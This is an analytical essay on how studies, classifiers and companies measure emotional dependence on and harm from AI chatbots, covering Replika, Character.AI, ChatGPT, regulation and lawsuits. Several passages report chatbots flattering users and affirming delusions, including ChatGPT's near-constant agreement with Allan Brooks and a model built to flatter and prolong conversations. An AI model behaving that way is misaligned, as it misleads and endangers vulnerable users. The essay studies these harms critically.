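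Companies also choose which of their own results to publish. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. But outside research isn't always fully independent either. The study by Nguyen and colleagues discloses that one of its two supervisors sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being and that a Google research award paid for part of the work.

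### Overreliance and harm in companion apps

Nguyen and colleagues used conversations that an earlier project had collected from users of Replika and Character.AI. That project surveyed 303 adults, 167 of whom agreed to donate their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues dropped 37 people who had sent only screenshots, then removed 41 transcripts that contained only storytelling roleplay. This left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

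Three to five annotators read each transcript and noted which of 14 overreliance-related behaviours and 35 kinds of harm each user message showed. They kept the labels that most of them supported.

| Behaviour | What counts | Transcripts (of 114) | User messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treating the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 58 | 457 |
| Sharing private life | Disclosing personal matters such as health, money or family trouble | 35 | 608 |
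| Emotional deference | Letting the chatbot judge one's feelings or guide important personal decisions | 13 | 87 |
| Compulsive return | Coming back despite trying to stop or knowing the cost | 1 | 1 |

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts but only 9.8% of user messages. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% can include users who do not rely too much on a chatbot. The widower from the earlier example would count towards it on his first evening if he mentioned missing his wife. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence, and the behaviours closest to dependence were much rarer. Users indicated in only five transcripts that the chatbot had reduced their need for other people.

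The 9.8% depends heavily on a few donors. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the messages with an overreliance-related behaviour, and two of them contained 43%. If those two people had declined to take part, the figure could have been quite different.

A bad outcome counted as harm only if it was linked to the chatbot. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked his name. His anger at that reply counts as harm, but his grief over the affair doesn't, because the affair had nothing to do with Replika.

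Most of the recorded harms were negative emotions of this kind, including anger, distress and sadness, but one was a divorce. The 12 transcripts also include a short chat that went badly because of mismatched humour, and one about a fictional breakup, which arguably should have been excluded with the roleplay. But the annotators could not record harm that a user never mentioned. The 10.5% is therefore a poor guide to how many people were seriously harmed.

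Reliance and harm are also not fully separate categories. "Emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours, and "dependency" is the second most common of the 35 harms. The two coincided 11 times. Some of the overlap between reliance and harm in the results therefore comes from the definitions and isn't evidence that one leads to the other.

### Human agreement and automatic detection

The annotators' agreement was fairly good for such a subjective task. Nguyen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows the number of annotators to vary:

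α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The median agreement score was 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms, where 1 is perfect agreement. Compulsive return had the lowest score, at 0.53.

They also report a median raw agreement of 76.5%, which is hard to reconcile with these values. When people make many yes-or-no judgements, the disagreement expected by chance can't be much above 50%, so an observed disagreement of 23.5% would limit α to about 1 − 23.5/50 = 0.53. The two statistics must cover different sets of messages. Perhaps the raw figure excludes the many messages to which nobody applied the label.

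The team then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the same behaviours. They ran the models on their own machines so that they wouldn't have to send intimate conversations to an AI company. Each model judged one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. The main score was F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

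F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for the behaviour and averaged at least 0.80 across "yes" and "no" answers. At least one configuration passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours.

This test is generous because the team tried 24 configurations for each behaviour and picked the best result on the same messages it used for testing. The configurations combined three models, or a majority vote among them, with three prompt styles and reasoning switched on or off. Only seven messages in the whole collection showed relief from loneliness. For that behaviour, GLM scored perfectly in some configurations, while Kimi found no cases in any.

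No configuration detected two of the behaviours, compulsive return and a reduced need for other people. Both are among the most relevant to dependence, but there was only one example of the first and five of the second, too few to show whether the models are bad at finding them.

The test sets also contained one real example for every four other messages, a far higher proportion than in the full collection of conversations. The best detector for "genuine companion" had a precision of 63% and a recall of 79%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the messages without that behaviour. Only 3.6% of user messages in the full collection showed the behaviour. If the detector had the same recall and error rate there, it would flag about 360 messages correctly and 1,450 wrongly, and its precision would fall to 20%.

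That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Half of the negative examples in the test showed some other overreliance-related behaviour, which makes them easier to mistake for positive ones. If all the false alarms came from messages like these, precision in the full collection would be about 66%. A developer would need to test the detector on ordinary conversations to find out where in this range its precision falls.

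### Why the rates do not apply to ChatGPT or Claude

Applying the 63.2% figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would be a serious mistake. It would imply that about 500 million people showed overreliance-related behaviour. Most people open ChatGPT or Claude for practical help, whereas people open Replika for company, so treating it as a companion is using it as intended.

Anthropic's 2025 study gives a sense of the difference. It classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective. If the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of those and in no others, they would appear in

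2.9% × 63.2% ≈ 1.8%

of all conversations. Even this calculation has no real basis, because someone who asks Claude how to apologize to a sister may behave quite differently from someone who talks to a Replika partner.

The figures from the companion apps also can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly 0.15%, because Nguyen and colleagues counted any of 14 behaviours, including ordinary disclosure, in histories of very different lengths.

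The sample is too small to give precise rates even for companion apps. If the 114 transcripts had been chosen at random, chance alone would leave a range of about 54% to 72% for the behaviours and 6% to 18% for harm. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Other researchers could still apply the definitions, for example to donated ChatGPT or Claude conversations.

### What Character.AI users said and what their chats showed

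People's stated reasons for using a chatbot can differ greatly from what they do with it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States. Of these, 237 also donated chats containing 464,687 messages in total. The researchers measured companionship in three ways.

| Source | What counted as companionship | Share |
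|---|---|---|
| Survey question with one permitted answer | Choosing it as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of respondents |
| Description in the person's own words | Describing the chatbot as, for example, a friend or partner | 51.0% of respondents |
| Donated chats | At least one companionship-oriented conversation | 92.9% of donors |

The survey question allowed only one main reason for using Character.AI, so a user could choose entertainment and still call one of its characters a friend. The mismatch therefore doesn't mean that most users were hiding something. A developer who asked only that question would miss most of the companionship that appears in the other two rows.

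The 92.9% figure is high partly because a donor needed only one companionship-oriented conversation to be counted. Donors shared an average of about 20 conversations each. If one conversation in eight were companionship-oriented, and these were spread at random, about 93% of people with 20 conversations would have at least one.

Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the chats, which suggests that the real share of conversations was much higher than one in eight. But 68.0% of the chats included romantic or intimate roleplay, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companionship in such scenes can be part of a story. A woman whose transcript contains only a roleplayed romance with a vampire might count as a companionship user here, but Nguyen and colleagues would exclude that transcript.

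The paper reports that 47.8% of donors who did not choose companionship as their main use had at least one companionship-oriented conversation, but this figure seems to be wrong. The paper also reports that 92.9% of all donors had such a conversation. For both figures to be right, at least 86% of donors would have to have chosen companionship, compared with 11.8% of everyone surveyed. About 80% of donors who mainly wanted entertainment had conversations involving emotional support, which also makes the 47.8% figure doubtful.

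The software used one model to summarize each conversation and another to classify the summary. Three annotators agreed with 93% of the classifications on average, but they were checking the model's answers rather than labelling the conversations from scratch. People tend to accept a plausible answer they have already been shown, so the 93% figure probably overstates the accuracy somewhat.

### The link with well-being

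People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions on subjects such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. The companionship group scored 0.48 lower, apparently in points on the questionnaire's scale, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, and how long and how intensively people had used chatbots. The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being, so the result is less likely to come from the wording of one question.

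The size of the gap depends on which variables the model adjusts for. In a model that included the size of people's social networks but left out intensity of use, the gap was only 0.22, and its 95% confidence interval nearly reached zero. This may be because the measure of intensity included questions about emotional connection to chatbots. Adjusting for intensity therefore means comparing companionship users with others who feel about as connected to their chatbots, which is an unusual comparison.

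Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, whereas in the MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes. But the MIT team measured minutes of use, while Zhang and colleagues combined self-reported time with questions about feelings and habits. The positive association also didn't appear in the statistical model that used donated chats.

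Naming companionship as the main use was more strongly linked to low well-being among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. This evidence is the most relevant to concerns about emotional dependence, but it is fragile because only about 133 people chose companionship, and neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions instead.

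Press summaries have overstated what the data show. Stanford HAI announced the study's journal publication under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), but the survey asked people only once, so it can't show that loneliness got worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that unhappy people may seek out AI companions. They also found no evidence that the link between companionship use and well-being differed between people with small and large social networks.

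Stanford University (2026) describes intense use among people with small social networks as correlated with poor well-being. Those people had lower well-being on average, but in the paper's regression, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, and the association was stronger for people with smaller networks. The regression therefore gives no reason to think that intensive chatbot use makes isolated people worse off, although it doesn't show that they benefit.

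### Who donates, and what they leave out

The people who donate may differ from those who refuse. About 55% of people in the survey behind the Replika and Character.AI collection agreed to share their data, but only 21% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents did. Zhang's respondents had to install a browser extension and download files, for a bonus of $20. Someone ashamed of a sexual roleplay might refuse, while someone who feels a chatbot saved her life might be eager to share her conversations.

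Only 237 of the 1,131 respondents donated transcripts, so the donated chats are weak evidence about the rest without further assumptions. About 220 donors had a companionship-oriented conversation. If none of the other 894 respondents had one, the share among all respondents would be 19%, and if all of them had one, it would be 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the donated chats alone can't rule them out.

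Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model when they analysed well-being. The method first estimates how likely each person was to donate, using information available for everyone. It then adjusts the main result:

Expected well-being among donors = prediction from measured traits + ρσλ

Here λ is larger for people who seemed unlikely to donate but did anyway. ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on donating and on well-being, and σ is the spread of the unmeasured influences on well-being. If people who donate for unmeasured reasons also tend to be unusually unhappy, ρ is negative, and the model corrects for the resulting bias.

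The correction is most convincing when some factor affects the decision to donate but not well-being, such as owning the right kind of computer. It can't recover conversations that donors withheld. Zhang and colleagues let people choose which chats to share, so a donor could share his adventure stories and leave out the chats he has with a character when he can't sleep.

Percentages based on donated transcripts can also change with how researchers divide and filter the chat histories. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, used donations from the same research project as Nguyen and colleagues. They counted 553 transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short ones and roleplay unconnected with the user's real identity. Nguyen and colleagues started with 155 and kept 114. The two teams used different filters and may also have divided the chat histories differently.

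Donated transcripts may also cover a short period. Only 63 of Nguyen and colleagues' initial donors had usable timestamps. For half of those, the full history spanned no more than about two and a half hours, far too short to show dependence developing.

The main advantage of donation is that researchers can link a conversation to the person who had it. Chu and colleagues grouped donors by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, and by how attached they felt to their chatbot. They found signs that Replika gave more advice to strongly attached users, but they treat these comparisons as exploratory. Nguyen and colleagues do not compare their labels with the donors' survey answers. Doing so could show whether people who defer to a chatbot in conversation also report feeling more attached to it.

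### Allan Brooks and OpenAI's classifiers

A single donated transcript can be useful when the person's story is already known. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, became convinced during long conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics (Wilkins, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*). According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness, and the episode lasted about three weeks before he broke free of the belief with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

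Adler read about the case and contacted Brooks, who gave him the full transcript. It was longer than all seven Harry Potter books, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler then ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had published after its research with MIT. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness".

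Neither label is among the 25 in OpenAI's first set of classifiers, so Adler presumably used the larger second set. Both labels describe ChatGPT's behaviour, not how dependent Brooks had become. The rates are strong evidence that the classifiers respond to conversations like his, and that OpenAI had published a tool that could have drawn attention to his conversation.

These results don't measure how often the classifiers raise false alarms, because Adler ran them on a conversation he already knew had gone wrong, and false alarms can occur only in conversations that haven't. If the same classifiers flagged 80% of ChatGPT's messages to everyone, the 85% flagged in Brooks's conversation would be unremarkable. ChatGPT might also constantly agree with a pupil who solves every equation correctly, and that agreement would be justified.

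As with OpenAI's weekly estimate, even a low false-positive rate could produce more false positives than real cases. Adler's result is compatible with a false-positive rate of either 0.01% or 1%. If 100 out of a million users were in a similar state to Brooks and the classifiers caught all of them, half of the flagged users would be real cases at the lower rate, but only about 1% would be at the higher rate.

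The transcript also can't show how many real cases the classifiers would catch. Its many messages all come from one man and one chain of events, in which each reply built on earlier ones. Another person might develop a delusion while ChatGPT agrees less openly, for example by answering detailed questions about a conspiracy without praising the user.

A fairer test would include many conversations of similar length, some from people who developed false beliefs and some from people who spent weeks on a novel or a real mathematical problem. Researchers could also check how early the classifiers distinguished the two groups, because a warning in Brooks's third week would have come too late to prevent most of the episode.

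## What conversation data can and cannot show about dependence and harm

Adler could make sense of Allan Brooks's transcript because he knew how the episode ended. OpenAI and Anthropic usually have only the conversation. To conclude from a flagged conversation that the chatbot harmed the user, they would have to show that the words reflect a feeling, that the feeling recurs, that the pattern amounts to dependence, that the dependence damages the user's life, and that the chatbot caused the damage.

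| Inference | Data that can support it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The words reflect a feeling | Classifier labels checked by human readers, or the user's own answer soon afterwards | Jokes, fiction, politeness |
| The feeling recurs | Labels linked to one account for weeks or months | Deleted chats, second accounts, other apps |
| The pattern amounts to dependence | Questionnaires, interviews, behaviour when the chatbot is unavailable | A habit the person could easily give up |
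| The dependence damages the person's life | Repeated surveys about friends, sleep and work, or accounts from relatives | Trouble that began earlier |
| The chatbot caused the damage | Trials that randomly assign the amount or style of use | A divorce or illness that explains both the use and the damage |

Classifiers provide good evidence only for the first two inferences, and for the second only if the developer follows accounts over time.

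Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 people. Of these, 90% meant what they wrote, half of those feel it repeatedly, and a fifth of those are dependent. Dependence damages the lives of 60% of the dependent people, and the chatbot is the cause in half of those cases. The number harmed in this way is

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27

These rates are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown. Errors in them compound, so if each of the last four rates were one and a half times as high, the estimate would be 137 people instead of 27.

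The calculation also leaves out people the classifier missed and people who were harmed without becoming dependent. For example, a man might stop speaking to his brother because of one piece of bad advice from a chatbot, and never use the chatbot again.

### Measuring something that nobody can observe

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses how computer systems measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as how good a teacher is. Researchers have to infer a construct from something they can observe, and the inference can be wrong even if the observations are accurate.

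One example is software that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated these as a measure of need. But Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients that one such program selected were Black.

Affective cues could mislead in a similar way. If women write about their feelings more than men do, a developer could conclude that women are more dependent when they are only more expressive.

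Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing a measurement for reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar results, and for several kinds of validity. Reliability is fairly easy to test because a developer can run the same classifier twice on the same conversation. They also point out that a changing result doesn't always mean a faulty instrument, and rerunning the classifier would help tell the difference. If a classifier flags a woman's conversations in March but not in April, she may have recovered. If it also gives a different answer when rerun on the March conversations, the classifier is probably at fault.

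A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to what it is meant to measure and nothing else. The classifiers for emotional cues have poor content validity as measures of dependence, because a dependent person may never use affectionate language or mention a failed attempt to cut back.

Measures of the same construct should also agree with one another (convergent validity) and should not mainly track a different one (discriminant validity). The MIT trial gives reason to doubt both, because affective cues tracked participants' loneliness at the start but not their early dependence scores.

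Agreement is also less reassuring when two measurements share a weakness. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Two such scores may agree because both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so both miss crimes that never led to an arrest. When Claude rates the same transcript for attachment and for reliance, the two ratings may likewise agree because they share a weakness.

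Predictive validity would be the most useful kind for a developer worried about harm. Labels would have it if, for example, flagged users were more distressed during an outage or had fewer friends six months later. OpenAI tracked the labels of heavy voice users for about three months, but it did not compare the labels with anything that happened to those users afterwards.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. A classifier can be valid enough for comparing two versions of ChatGPT but not for judging whether a particular user is dependent.

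### Four hard cases

Suppose a woman who lives alone opens ChatGPT whenever she starts to panic. She asks for a recipe, a packing list or help with a crossword clue, and the exchange calms her. She can no longer get through an evening without it. A classifier would correctly label the text of every conversation as practical. Usage counts would show that she returns many times a night, but a nurse who studies between shifts could have the same counts. A researcher would have to ask them both why they open the chatbot to tell them apart.

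Some people describe compulsive use of this kind. Neuroscience News reports on an analysis of hundreds of user experiences that identified three patterns of chatbot addiction: roleplay and fantasy, emotional attachment, and endless loops of questions and answers. The accounts came from Reddit users who chose to write about their problems, so the analysis can't show how common the loops are. But it is a reason not to assume compulsive users will sound emotional.

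Heavy users who divide their time among several apps are also hard for any one company to identify. Suppose a man talks to chatbots for four hours every night, with an hour each on ChatGPT, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. Each company sees only one hour, which may not stand out. If an update makes ChatGPT more distant and he spends that hour on Replika instead, OpenAI's count of attached users may fall by one even though he still spends four hours a night with chatbots. His phone's screen-time record would show all four hours, as would a survey about chatbot use in general, but none of the companies has either unless he provides it.

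The third person has stopped seeing her friends and never mentions it, but her conversations may contain signs of the change. Last year she asked for restaurants that could seat six, and now she asks for recipes for one. A developer could try to build a classifier for such signs, but she might only be saving money, and many users would object to a company using these requests to guess about their social lives.

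A simpler way to study dependence is to ask users directly. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who had used an AI companion or chatbot in the past month. They measured problematic dependence with six indicators, including impaired control over use and displacement of offline communication. Those two come close to measuring what conversation data misses. Feeling understood by the chatbot, another of the six, is weaker evidence of dependence because a person can feel understood and still be able to stop. The study also surveyed participants only once, so it relied on them noticing that they had withdrawn from others.

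The last case is a retired teacher who tells Claude every evening that she loves it and then has dinner with her neighbours. The classifier correctly detects recurring affection, but it would be a mistake to infer dependence from that. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial about attachment to AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, and sees cause for concern when the person repeatedly struggles to adapt to changes in it, with real consequences.

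Someone in serious trouble can use the same words. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a chatbot called Lexa that she would always love it. She also wrote that she had little else to live for and that her school attendance was poor. Nguyen and colleagues cite her as an example of dependency and attachment, which they list as harms. But she had come to Lexa with family problems that it did not cause, and it had encouraged her to seek support from people. Even someone who reads the whole transcript can't tell whether she would have been better off without Lexa.

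### What classifiers do better than surveys

These cases count against using conversation data to diagnose individuals. For some other purposes, it is the best data available.

Classifiers can find rare groups that surveys would mostly miss. If 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, as OpenAI estimates, a random survey of 1,000 users would include one or two of them. To reach 100, OpenAI would need about 67,000 responses. A classifier could pick out accounts whose users probably belong to this group, and the developer could then invite those users to a survey or an interview.

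Conversation data also doesn't depend on memory. People may not remember how often they turned to ChatGPT for comfort last month, but the labels on their conversations would at least give an estimate.

Perhaps the strongest argument for classifiers is that they can quickly detect the effects of a model update. Suppose a developer gives a new model to a million randomly chosen users, keeps another million on the old one, and classifies one conversation from each user. If users seek comfort in 1% of conversations with the old model and 1.1% with the new one, the difference is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is almost certainly not due to chance. A survey of a few thousand people could not detect a change that small.

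Because the developer assigned the models at random, it could also conclude that the new model caused the increase. The main risk is that the classifier's errors differ between the two models. If the new model's responses include more questions about feelings, people's replies may become more explicit and easier to classify, even if the same number of people want comfort.

Such an experiment would show that the model changed what people write. To learn whether it also changed their lives, a developer would have to survey both groups later, at modest cost.

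### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers also disagree about what kind of problem the instruments should measure. Many treat heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, similar to compulsive gambling. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, studies that take this approach tend to focus on observable behaviour rather than emotions. The review notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis.

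Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Their main objection is the lack of evidence that people suffer serious consequences or become unable to function. A questionnaire that doesn't test for such harm can classify ordinary enthusiasm as addiction. For example, a programmer who thinks about ChatGPT during meetings, uses it more than he did last year and gets irritable when it is down has some classic signs of addiction (preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal), but the reason may just be that it makes his job easier.

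*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that some questionnaires built around addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot to get things done. Others ask about strong emotional attachment but not about signs of dependence. If a developer validated a classifier against one of these questionnaires, the classifier would have the same flaw.

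Some of the best evidence that people can depend on a chatbot comes from cases where a company removed a feature or shut down an app. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users responded with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of clinical and conceptual research, compares these reactions to withdrawal but does not claim that they amount to a diagnosable addiction. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar reports from users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some had anxiety and trouble sleeping, and described the closure as the loss of a relationship.

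Events like these show how people cope without a chatbot, which conversations with a working one can't. But grief doesn't necessarily indicate addiction, since people also grieve when a pet dies. Many of the Replika accounts also come from an online forum, where people who weren't upset had little reason to post.

Grief is easier to understand if the bond is a form of attachment. In attachment theory, people seek closeness to someone who comforts them in distress and makes them feel secure enough to face the world. The researcher Julian De Freitas argues that AI companions can play this role, according to Harvard D3. Unlike a celebrity, a chatbot replies, and it is always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone. De Freitas doesn't consider attachment harmful in itself, and he distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that can cause anxiety, for example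 when the companion becomes inconsistent.

Others doubt that the comparison holds very well. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* cites work arguing that AI may imitate some functions of a close relationship but lacks reciprocity, mutual obligation and sacrifice. How much this matters to the person being comforted is debatable, since infants become attached to their parents long before they understand sacrifice.

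*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when people lose an AI companion or the companion changes, states that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on such companions as a clinical disorder. People can still be harmed by their attachment to a companion, for example by losing sleep, money or a marriage over it.

Theories of compulsive use and of attachment make different predictions about how people react when a developer replaces a model. If a woman uses a chatbot compulsively for relief, any equally soothing chatbot should satisfy her. If she is attached to one in particular, even a better model may not console her. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a similar test of whether difficulty adapting to a change in one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress better than general dependence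 on AI does. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

Developers could contribute to such a test by counting how many of a retired model's heavy users left, how many carried on as before and how many kept asking for the old model. They would still have to survey these users months later to find out who was distressed.

Until researchers agree on a theory, a developer can at least say which one it is using, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend whenever a concept has competing meanings. An addiction researcher would want to know whether the users in OpenAI's weekly estimate can stop, and an attachment researcher would want to know whether the bond makes them more secure or more anxious, but the published figure doesn't show either.

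### What OpenAI did with its findings

Almost all the large-scale figures come from the companies that sell the chatbots, and outsiders know little about how the companies use these figures internally. An exception is a November 2025 New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, in which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe what happened after OpenAI's study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users.

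Safety researchers told the reporters that the study gave them the idea of encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees said that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. OpenAI announced break reminders in August 2025, more than four months after publishing the study.

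The internal critics had a point, because the link between heavy use and worse outcomes was a correlation, and the groups of heavy users were small. But a company needs much weaker evidence to justify a break reminder than to conclude that its product harms people. If the correlation had turned out to be misleading, the reminder would only have mildly annoyed some users.

OpenAI seems to have given other measurements more weight. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes from the investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about a model in spring 2025 that flattered people and prolonged conversations too readily. OpenAI overruled the team after randomized tests showed that users kept coming back. The company could have run its emotional classifiers in the same tests. If the new model had also increased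 signs of dependence, the return visits would have been harder to treat as good news.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters knew what had happened to each person, but not how many similar cases they had missed. For its weekly estimate, OpenAI can count millions of users, but it doesn't know what happened to any of them.

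### What regulators can ask for

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The seven included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, but not Anthropic. The FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harmful effects, especially on children and teenagers. OpenAI said it would engage constructively and answer the agency's questions directly.

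The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer, so the agency could obtain the error rates and definitions that OpenAI has left out of its publications. But the answers go to the FTC, not the public, and any published report could take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and released its report in September 2024. On the same schedule, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

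California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, a definition that arguably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. When the governor signed the law, Character.AI said it would comply.

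These reports will contain little about dependence. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night, or a woman who asks it for recipes to keep panic away, might never trigger a crisis referral. The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret. A total of 100,000 could mean 100,000 people referred once each or 5,000 people referred 20 times each. An operator whose classifier misses most suicidal users would report a low number and might look safer than a competitor with a better classifier.

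The reports would be more useful if operators also had to disclose how many users they have, how many different people they referred, and the precision and recall of the system that triggers referrals. Even then, the reports would measure acute crises, not the slower process of withdrawing from other people in favor of a chatbot.

### Flagged messages as evidence in court

Lawsuits can reveal details about one person that aggregate figures don't contain. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents claim that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to their complaint, the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died.

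OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response. It argued that he had violated its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

If the parents' numbers are right, they are good evidence for the first two inferences, that the system detected distress in his words and that the distress recurred and became more frequent. The flags don't show that he was dependent on ChatGPT or that it caused his death. But the lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI knew and whether it should have acted, and a company may have a duty to respond to signs of danger whatever their cause.

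The flags also show a difference between research and moderation. OpenAI designed its study of voice users so that nobody would read their conversations, which is reasonable for estimating an average. But a system that looks for people in danger is of little use unless it can lead to action on a particular account. How much action is appropriate depends partly on how often the system raises false alarms, which one person's record can't reveal. If it also flags 20 messages a week from many novelists and psychology students, automatically calling their families would do harm.

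Plaintiffs are still filing similar claims. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, allege that OpenAI had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users but failed to intervene, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In the same week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits accusing OpenAI of various illegal activities. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated, share counsel and use large identical passages. Their agreement therefore does not come from eight independent investigations.

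Few of these claims have been fully tested in court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. As Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains, the ruling was about whether the case could proceed alongside a separate one in state court. It did not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. The state court has combined the state case with a dozen others.

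As such cases proceed, the families' lawyers can demand internal documents that outside researchers cannot, including validation results for classifiers and staff messages about what the flags meant. But each side will present the documents that help it, courts often keep commercially sensitive material sealed, and a settlement could end a case before the public sees any of the documents.
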